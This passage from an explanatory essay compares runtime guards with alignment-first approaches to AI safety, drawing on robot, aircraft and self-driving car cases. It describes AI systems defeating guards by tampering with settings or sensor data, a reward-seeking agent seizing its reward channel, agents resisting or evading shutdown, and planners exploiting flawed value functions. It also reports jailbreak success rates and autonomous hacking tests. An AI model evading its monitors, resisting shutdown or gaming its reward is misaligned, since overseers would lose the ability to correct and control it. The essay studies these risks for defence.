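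A second sensor of a different kind helps more, because the guard can act on the shorter of the two distances and the attacker must then fool both sensors to hide an obstacle. However, this also makes it easier to stop the robot, since one false short reading from either sensor is enough. Larger margins also make the robot stop more often, because on a busy pavement there is nearly always something within a few metres. A robot that brakes for all of it will make few deliveries.

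### What the guarantee assumes

A runtime guard can guarantee safety only if its information is correct to within a known error, the backup is safe wherever the guard may switch to it, the guard and backup are independent of the untrusted controller, and there is enough time to act.

Guards can check their own inputs for a missing sensor signal or a value outside the plausible range. Neither check would catch the attack on the delivery robot, because a distance of 6 metres is plausible.

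A backup that is safe in most places may be dangerous in others. Braking is a good response on the pavement, but a robot that stops on a tram track could be hit by a tram. Its designers have to either keep the robot from entering such places unless it can get out again, or give it a different backup there.

Independence matters because a single cause can disable several protections at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Serve's robot in Chicago, for example, lost three sensors at once. If the guard relies on the same camera as the AI model, dirt on the lens can corrupt the input to both. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, uses a lens partly covered by dirt or an insect to test a guard for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The design lets the guard use other reliable sources, such as duplicate sensors or the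 pilot.

Cofer describes a guard for the same task that estimates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, motion sensors and conventional image processing. In a demonstration, the engineers deliberately trained the neural network only on morning images and used it in the afternoon. When the aircraft strayed, the guard intervened. It could slow the aircraft as well as stop it, which gave the network time to improve its estimate and avoided unnecessary stops on the runway.

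An AI model could also defeat a guard by rewriting its settings or feeding it false sensor data. The mathematical guarantee holds even for a controller with the worst possible aims, but only if the controller can't do either of these things.

A runtime guard must allow for the time its own calculations take. At 5 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of delay means a delivery robot must begin to stop half a metre earlier.

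Even when all four conditions hold, a guard enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, points out that a program can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a boundary, but not whether an image classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because there is no exact specification of a Persian cat. The braking guard is likewise limited to measuring the distance to obstacles. It has no information about traffic signals, so it would have been little help in Tallinn, where Starship's robot misread one. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the AI component. If they cannot, the architecture loses its main advantage.

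### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the same structure, but it guards a human pilot instead of an AI model. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

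The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

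The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in 2014, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported her figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of such collisions. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and a count of rescues leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. Still, the US Navy's experience supports their case. The system on its F/A-18s only gave the pilot warnings and guidance, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), and an unconscious pilot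 cannot respond to either. The Navy and Marine Corps have since decided to install automatic recovery, and AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports their admission that it could have prevented several fatal crashes.

The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it avoid interfering with the pilot, and their third that it prevent a crash. Pilots can switch it off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled out when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

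The system also stays inactive if a component it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible when the primary controller is a trained pilot who is usually conscious. If the controller is an untrusted AI model, a guard that switches itself off leaves the machine unprotected.

Auto GCAS meets the conditions for the guarantee unusually well because it has advantages that a runtime guard on a city street lacks: the ground does not move, the map is already on board, engineers know how the aircraft responds, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every case.

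### Tempe and San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision.

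A car travelling at 40 miles an hour (about 18 metres a second) needs about 26 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car first detected Herzberg from about 100 metres away, which left ample room to stop, but it was only about 21 metres away when it identified the emergency. By then, even hard braking could only have made the impact less severe.

The car did not brake hard, because Uber had disabled the guards that might have made it do so. Streetsblog USA reported that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off because it was incompatible with Uber's software. Uber's developers had also disabled their system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, according to the article *Blind Spot*. Like the F-16 pilots, they were unwilling to accept a guard that activated when it should not.

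The human operator was the backup. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The system alerted her about 0.2 seconds before impact, which is too late for even an attentive person to take over. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the collision.

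A driverless car's fallback manoeuvre injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had struck her and thrown her into the path of the car, which was operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, failed to detect that she was pinned underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that Cruise at first misrepresented what had happened.

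Cruise described the defect in a recall notice filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. After a collision, the software made the car either pull over or stay still, depending on details such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It could wrongly make the car pull over if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and corrected the fault with new software.

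Pulling over is a reasonable response to most crashes because a car stopped in traffic may cause another one, but it is safe only if the car can reach the roadside without hurting anyone. Cruise's software lacked correct information about the person under the car, so it pulled over, which would have been safe in the situation it had inferred but was dangerous in the real one. A rule that the car must always stay still after a crash would have prevented this injury, but it would also leave cars standing on railway crossings. Cruise's backup therefore needed good perception as much as the driving software did.

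### Robots run by general-purpose models

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. People can give these robots tasks that nobody listed in advance, so engineers are less sure which limits to specify.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on runtime guards for robots. Or, who founded the company STATE16, focuses mainly on silent failures, in which a robot acts with apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world without a software crash. His example is a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. It travels at 1.2 m/s, has a delay of 0.25 seconds before braking, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres of clear space to stop. Because something blocks its view, it can be sure of only 0.8 metres, so the right decision is to refuse or change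 the movement.

Existing protections could miss this. A filter that looks for harmful instructions will pass a harmless one such as "move to the target pallet". The motor controller may also accept the command if it relies on an out-of-date map that shows free space. A control barrier function has the same weakness, since it assumes the robot's estimate of its surroundings is correct. This is why Or wants a guard to test the estimate as well as the action. The guard could approve a movement only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. As a map gets older or a view gets worse, more situations become possible and the guard permits fewer movements. The delivery robot would have braked in time if its guard had treated a 2-metre error as possible.

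Or proposes that a guard should check seven things before a robot moves:

- whether the action fits what people want
- whether the robot's information is reliable
- whether its body can perform the action
- whether local rules permit it
- whether it will stay safe over the next few seconds
- whether there is a fallback
- whether the records would let an investigator reconstruct the decision

He found that none of the research fields he surveyed covers the whole list. He offers the scheme as a way to compare guards, not as a finished design.

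More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of seven independent checks wrongly rejected 1% of good actions, the guard would reject nearly 7% of them, and operators might start switching checks off, as Uber's developers did. The check on what people want also differs from the others because engineers have no formula for it. They can calculate a stopping distance, but not whether a robot has put a hot pan "somewhere safe". A second AI model could make that judgement, but it would be about as hard to verify as the model it was guarding.

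## The argument for securing the system rather than aligning the model

Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in dependable computing, state the system-first position bluntly: "we should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". Their argument is about assurance, which means justified confidence that a system has the properties it needs. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can be confident that a critical system is safe without knowing how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires.
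2. Nobody has that knowledge of a large neural network.
3. Further training does not close the gap, because it leaves a huge number of defects, each of them rare.
4. Engineers can build external checks that they do understand.
5. Engineers should therefore aim for safe use of AI, and treat the model as an untrusted part.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want model makers to provide interfaces to which the builders of applications can attach their own checks.

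### What testing can establish

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* why long testing can't replace understanding for critical systems. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half. (If every hourly failure probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the exact figure is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1).) To support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, this would take more than a century.

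Aircraft makers meet the target because they know a lot about their designs before testing starts. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours of operation without failure let them predict about 10n more. Makers also need that confidence only for a new type's first year, when few copies are flying. If the fleet flies 100,000 hours that year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and the year's service then provides evidence for the next one.

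No such multiplier applies to a neural network, because nobody can justify the initial 95%. Researchers have begun to link some concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that this was still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

Their reasoning is strongest where the safety target is extreme. A small firm, by contrast, might accept one wrong payment in 500. If its agent made about 1,500 correct payments in a row, the firm could be 95% confident that the agent met that target. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing could be adequate for many uses where lives are not at risk. But the firm's figure would apply only to ordinary invoices, not to those sent by an adaptive attacker.

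### Rare defects

Developers of language models use further training to suppress false or harmful outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the results always to be imperfect because there are so many defects and each is so rare. In an invented example, a payments agent has 10,000 defects that each affect one invoice in 10 million, so together they spoil one invoice in 1,000. A developer who does the considerable work of finding and repairing 100 of them reduces the error rate by only 1%.

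However, training can correct many defects at once. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get round their refusal to help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by about four-fifths, which OpenAI credits to new training techniques. Still, with a failure rate of 8.5%, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors users it considers high-risk and has the model refuse them more often.

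These results support the claim that training alone cannot provide assurance, but not Bloomfield and Rushby's stronger statement that aligning opaque models is "an intractable problem". A method can fall far short of assurance and still prevent most of the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby's own position is milder than that phrase suggests, since they describe work on a model's internal tuning as welcome and necessary but insufficient.

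### Adding AI to an industrial plant

The case for external checks is easiest to see in a factory or power station. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes two designs for adding AI to a plant that already runs on conventional software.

Some plants have an independent safety function, separate equipment that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Winther and Fredriksen would keep this equipment and the old control program when they add the AI. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the plant's state and lets either the AI or the old program act. If the AI performs badly, the old program takes over, and if that does not help, the safety function shuts the plant down. The AI's errors can reduce production, but they are a problem of reliability rather than safety. Engineers only have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere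 with the shutdown equipment. The AI can even keep learning while the plant runs, because the safety argument does not depend on what it has learned.

In other plants, the control program itself keeps the process safe and there is no separate shutdown system. If engineers add AI to such a plant, the old program becomes the backup. The plant's safety then depends on the usual conditions for runtime assurance: control passes to the backup in time, the backup is safe when it takes over, and neither the AI nor the monitor can disable it.

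Winther and Fredriksen consider this design workable in many cases, depending on how fast the plant can change state. A payments agent is a bad case, since the money may be gone seconds after the order. The firm could slow the process down by holding every payment to a new account for a day while someone calls the supplier.

External checks also limit performance. A monitor that checks the AI's outputs rejects any action it cannot verify as safe, including actions better than any that conventional software would find. Monitoring the state of the plant instead gives the AI more freedom because the monitor can wait until the last safe moment to intervene.

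### Guards that need AI

Bloomfield and Rushby concede in their longer report that engineers often cannot build a guard they fully understand, because many guards need AI to perceive the scene. Conventional software can keep a drone inside a block of airspace, since ordinary navigation equipment can measure its position. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard must locate other road users. If the guard relies on the car's AI to detect them, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses.

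Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could use radar or lidar (which measures distance by laser) and simple rules to avoid collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident, citing tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections. A guard with better perception could react earlier and more gently, but it would probably need AI.

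One response is to use a guard that is as different as possible from the main system. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive, because nobody can feasibly verify the independence and some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. If one in ten of the situations that defeat the main system also defeats the guard, the two fail together once in 100,000 demands, 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent.

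Bloomfield and Rushby therefore give diverse AI guards a smaller role. In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a simple shutdown system provides the assurance. They propose similar layers for a car. An AI-based safety system with its own perception would handle most dangerous situations smoothly. The safety case would rest on a crude but well-understood emergency brake beneath it, which would be needed so rarely that passengers would tolerate it.

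Designers can also change the task so that the guard needs less perception. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track instead of sharing the road. The same method would work for a delivery robot that used only crossings where the traffic light sent its state by radio. With such a crossing in Tallinn, where a Starship robot misread a red light, the guard could have checked the light without interpreting an image. But a city would have to install the transmitters, and the robot could no longer go everywhere there was a pavement.

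### Tasks that nobody can specify

Much office work has no limits that an engineer could write down. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard to specify for a general-purpose agent and hard to check, and they describe the usual standard as "I know it when I see it". For example, a conventional program cannot check whether an email to an angry customer struck the right tone. It can still check some outputs, such as whether a timetable puts two classes in one room, however the AI produced them.

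In 2024 they examined guards that enforce broad principles, such as ethical rules or laws, on a general-purpose model. They concluded that such guards provide neither automated protection nor assurance, because applying a principle correctly requires knowledge of the situation. For instance, a guard for a model that rewrites text may be unable to tell whether the user is improving an essay written in a second language or disguising plagiarism. They advised attaching guards to particular applications, where somebody knows the purpose and can list the hazards.

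Theoretical work has since found that some limits on filters cannot be removed by better engineering. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that inspect a model's inputs or outputs without seeing its internal workings. Under assumptions common in cryptography, they proved that there are models for which no filter much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful requests from innocent ones. They proved a related result for outputs, which applies even to some filters with more computing power than the model. A developer could try to avoid the limit on requests by using a filter as powerful as the model, but would then have to align the filter.

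Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from external filters alone, which is nearly the opposite of Bloomfield and Rushby's advice. But they proved only that models can exist for which such filters fail. They acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail on a commercial model. Nor does it rule out simple guards. As they point out, an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A program can check an account number against a list of approved payees much more easily than it can decide whether a business plan will hurt somebody.

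### Context the model cannot see

Another argument for working on the system would apply even if researchers understood models perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output causes harm usually depends on facts the model does not have. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

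They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing. As an exception, they want models to refuse to produce a few kinds of content that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* gives model-level measures a larger role and objects to any blanket rule about where safety work belongs.

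Guards can lack context too. A filter that reads the same email as the model has no more information about the link than the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore favours checks that have extra information, wherever they run. A bank may know that 40 other customers have reported an account for fraud, which neither the payments agent nor a guard on the firm's computer could determine from the invoice. A developer that monitors an account over many conversations also has more information than a model answering one request.

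The missing information is also becoming easier to supply in some uses. A payments agent may have access to years of correspondence with a supplier, and could notice that a request to change banks is out of character. Its training affects whether it looks for such discrepancies and how it responds to them. An attacker who runs the model can still withhold the context, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for deliberate misuse, which is their main subject. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they do not discuss models with bad aims of their own.

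### Teams of well-behaved agents

A system made of several models may not behave well even when each model does alone. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams served business goals better but produced less aligned work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

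In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even if the program had treated only those 27, the average cost would have been $1,445. The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal, and the researchers recorded which one they chose.

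Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another task.

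Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the code. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would miss sick patients. Differences in how often agents tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The same explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

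Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one programmer agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. For most models, this made the teams nearly as safe as the single agents, or safer.

The experiment supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to assess the whole system, but it gives developers no reason to neglect alignment. The safety lead was another copy of the same model, and appointing it worked because that model tended to protect patients when this was clearly its job. A model with bad aims would have made a poor safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so appointing a safety lead may work differently with others.

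### How remote the severe threats are

An AI system that can defeat its guards would undermine this approach. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that guarding artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, is infeasible. For these most capable systems, they turned instead to ways of aligning the AI's goals with human ones, an approach whose advocates they otherwise disagree with.

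In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this conclusion by saying that general intelligence is a long way off. They say that concern about AI taking over society distracts regulators, and they would rather prepare for "fairly good" AI, only a little more powerful than the systems of 2025, acting together with people. They include help with cyberattacks among the dangers of such AI.

Their timing can be checked most directly in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April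 2026. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. The models were also carrying out an assigned task, so the test provides no evidence that they would attack a network on their own initiative.

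The results support Bloomfield and Rushby's worry about AI-assisted attacks, but not their confidence that the more severe threats are remote. A guard works only while the model cannot tamper with it, and a model that can find an unplanned route through a hardened network might also find one to a guard running on the same network. The institute did not test this, but engineers can no longer treat a guard as independent just because it is a separate program.

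Narrower permissions are a partial answer. If the payments agent can only draft orders, and the bank keeps the list of approved payees on its own computers, the agent would have to break into the bank to change the list. This works less well the more the agent needs to do. A software agent that installs programs and manages servers needs many of the permissions that an intruder would want.

Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on protection outside the system. Against a truly dangerous AI, they expect the real defence to be "coordinated destructive resistance", meaning people acting together to disable it. For lesser threats, they want society to become more resilient. *Beyond Alignment* makes a similar case by comparing AI to medicines, which regulators monitor after release and withdraw if necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five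 hours* that, after the institute's results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

Such protection is useful whatever a model's aims are, but it depends on people noticing the danger while they can still act. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour this approach, acknowledge that these defences impose a great cost on the rest of society and that there is no legal way to make developers pay their share.

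### Where the argument holds

The argument for securing the system is strongest where a simple program that the model cannot tamper with can measure how close the system is to causing harm and act in time to prevent it. How well a system meets these conditions depends on its task as well as its model.

| System | What the guard has to judge | How far the argument holds |
|---|---|---|
| Plant with an independent shutdown | Pressure and temperature | Fully for the hazards that the shutdown covers |
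| Delivery robot | Distance to obstacles; the colour of a traffic signal | Well for obstacles in its path, less well for signals that it has to read by camera |
| Payments agent with a fixed list of suppliers | Whether the account is on the list | Well for payments to strangers, poorly for bills that the firm does not owe |
| General-purpose office agent | Whether an action is what the user wanted | Only for actions that its permissions rule out |
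| Model able to get round its guards | Whether the model is trying to do so | Hardly at all, unless people can keep it away from anything dangerous |

A firm can often make an agent easier to guard by narrowing its job, for example by letting it pay known suppliers but not negotiate prices or settle disputes.

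## The argument for alignment first, and whether an aligned system must still withstand attack

People who put alignment first begin with the case that is hardest for runtime guards, a model capable enough to get round them. In their view, developers should not build a system that would look for a way round. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, developed this position in articles for Arbital, a website of explanatory texts. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the rule as "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

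### Searches that should not run

The non-adversarial principle treats an AI as a search through possible strategies for one that produces the required result. Suppose the payments agent has to clear every overdue bill, but its daily spending cap is too low. A capable agent may then search for ways past the cap, such as splitting a payment, persuading the owner to raise the cap or logging in as the owner. A guard tries to make sure that this search fails. Under the principle, developers should not run the search at all, even if they are confident that it will fail.

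Such a search does not require malice. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence that no real computer could run. AIXI picks the actions that bring it the highest numbers through its reward channel. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that AIXI's creators would control the channel and train AIXI by rewarding good behaviour. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get higher rewards by seizing the channel from them. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to maximise its reward.

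Yudkowsky's position still allows barriers. If developers don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't use a connection if it had one, and then keep it disconnected anyway. Arbital compares the barrier to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts, even though nobody intends it to. If the AI does try to escape, its developers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong. In runtime assurance, by contrast, engineers consider it normal for a Simplex guard to override the AI many times a day.

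### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to prevent harm. Directing means giving the AI the right aims in some area, so that nobody minds if its searches there succeed. Limiting means building an AI that does not think or act in areas where its developers have not aligned it. Opposing means trying to stop an AI that would do harm if it could. The table applies them to a payments agent that finds an administrator's password for the firm's bank account.

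| Method | What the agent does | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Reports the password to the owner | The agent's aims and its judgement of consequences |
| Limiting | Ignores the password, because nobody has cleared it for this use | The agent's ability to recognise what nobody has cleared |
| Opposing | Tries the password, and the bank's software blocks it | The bank having prepared for the attempt |

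Limiting resembles a list of permissions, but the limit is part of how the agent makes decisions. A list of approved payees on the bank's computers counts as opposing if the agent would pay other people whenever the list failed.

Yudkowsky's approach relies on directing and limiting, and uses opposing only as a fallback. One such fallback is a lever that cuts power to the computing centre, which is worth installing, but the plan should not depend on it. Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* advises designers to begin as if no such fallbacks existed, so that they concentrate on building an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

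Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) turns this advice into a thought experiment. Suppose the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, the developers should treat that as a bug now, however unlikely the situation is. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that its software would blow up a rocket when four planets lined up. Its engineers would fix the program even if the planets would not line up again for a century, because the failure shows that the code handles some general case wrongly.

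The test favours some designs over others. Programmers could watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, but this assumes they can react in time. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI detect the gain and pause itself until somebody approves. He also prefers lists of permitted plans to lists of forbidden ones, because a list of permitted plans excludes new options until people approve them.

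A commenter called Paul on the Arbital version thought the test might be too strict for an AI made of many interacting parts. He asked whether such an AI would have to stay safe if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He doubted that such large gaps would open up without the other parts detecting them, so he also doubted that designing for them was important. The reply was that a good design should detect when one part gets too far ahead and shut down safely. This advice is easy to follow if a program can measure the gap, but nobody in the discussion explained how it would.

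### Why barriers might not hold

The case for treating barriers as a fallback depends partly on the claim that designers cannot list every strategy an AI might use. An AI on a disconnected computer might send mobile-phone signals by timing its use of memory, or persuade an operator to connect it. Arbital's concern is that an AI might also use strategies nobody has thought of yet.

This premise is weaker when one measurement covers every strategy. The delivery robot's braking guard compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance, so its designers do not need to know why the AI is steering towards someone. The premise is stronger for harms such as fraud, which an AI can commit in many ways that no single measurement covers.

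Another premise is that models grow more capable, so a barrier that stopped last year's model may not stop the next one. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating the hardest one in about eight months.

Barriers that hold only against weak systems will fail as those systems improve, even if their aims stay the same. The developer may get no warning, because an AI that cannot get past a barrier can behave exactly like one whose aims give it no reason to.

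Together these premises make a good case for alignment in any system likely to become too powerful for its barriers to contain, but a weak one for a small robot with a fixed top speed. Developers who accept the premises could also stop making a system more powerful until they can align it.

### Shutdown, verification and outsiders

Nobody knows how to build a capable agent that fully satisfies the non-adversarial principle. Arbital calls this "a major open problem" and illustrates it with a shutdown button. An AI that has to fetch coffee cannot do so after it is switched off, so if it searches widely enough for ways to get the coffee, it will also find reasons to prevent the shutdown.

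Simple ways of making an agent accept shutdown create new problems. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for fetching coffee and none if it shuts down first. It has a reason to stop people from using its shutdown button. If its developers add 12 points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, it has a reason to get the button pressed. If they add exactly 10, it gains nothing either way, so it has no reason to keep the button working. An agent that must shut down on command might first start another program to fetch the coffee. Keeping the agent from thinking about the button is also hard, because any accurate model of its surroundings includes the button.

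Developers would also struggle to know whether they had succeeded. Yudkowsky contrasts building a bridge, which requires finding one design that stands up, with designing an encryption scheme, which must withstand every possible attack. No number of failed attacks proves that a scheme is secure. He thinks AI safety shares this difficulty because a powerful AI will search for the extreme cases of whatever goal it has.

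His comparison also counts against relying mainly on alignment. A safety case needs evidence, and developers who cannot tell whether a system satisfies the principle have a strong reason to keep their barriers. Yudkowsky recommends designs simple enough to analyse mathematically, but today's large neural networks are far too complex for that.

Developers may also not have time to finish alignment before they turn to other safety work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. It also rejects the hope that one brilliant idea will make AI safe, and recommends defence in depth before and after deployment.

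The principle also covers only conflict between an AI and its operators. Yudkowsky says that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, which he calls "a large 'if'". Even then, a fraudster could deceive the payments agent, so the agent would need robustness against outsiders. It is less obvious whether its aims need the same kind of robustness when nobody is attacking.

### Whether a planner exploits its own values

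Participants in an online forum debated this question in 2023. The person who raised it accepted that a public chatbot has to withstand users who try to break it, but did not see why a powerful AI's safety should have to withstand attack in general. In that person's view, imagining that the AI would try to break its own safety properties assumes that somebody has already built an unsafe AI.

One answer was that the agent's own planning produces the attack. In many designs, one part of the agent proposes plans, another predicts their outcomes, and a learned value function scores those outcomes. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score. Suppose developers train an agent to make diamonds, but its value function scores fakes, which are far cheaper to produce, as highly as real diamonds. Nobody corrected this error because no fakes appeared in training. A strong planner searching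 for the highest score will eventually find the fakes. Its search has the same effect as an attacker's search for inputs that the value function gets wrong, even though the planner has no hostile intent.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how easily people overlook such plans. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a machine motivated to improve the compression of its sensory data would do science and create art. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would improve compression more by building devices that send it encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because the apparently random data would then compress to almost nothing.

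Others in the forum exchange replied that an agent need not search for its own errors. People rely on methods that have worked before, rather than considering every possible plan and choosing whichever feels best. They also avoid methods likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing plan imaginable. An agent trained on real diamonds would have learned to study geology or visit jewellers. Making the fakes takes a different process, which it would have no reason to investigate. On this view, the value function helped form the agent's habits during training, but getting a high score from it never became the agent's goal.

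The other side doubted that these habits would be enough after deployment, when new conditions cause errors that never came up in training. A clever agent can also reach a strange plan by reasoning sincerely from its values. For example, someone who cares about saving lives might conclude that copying people's minds into a computer counts as saving them, although human evolution didn't prepare anyone for that option.

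Some of the disagreement came from confusing false beliefs with mistaken values. An agent that wants a million dollars will reject a plan to trick itself into believing it has the money, because it can predict that the money will not exist. But if it has learned to value counterfeit notes as if they were real money, it will print them and be satisfied.

Both sides accepted that an agent is optimising its value function if it searches through possible futures and takes the action with the highest score. They disagreed about whether capable agents will work that way, and neither side had an experiment to settle it. A small change in the surrounding software can also change whether an agent works this way. A payments agent that drafts one order and sends it does little searching. If the firm has it write 1,000 drafts and send the one a second model rates highest, errors in the ratings matter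 much more.

### Choosing the best of a million plans

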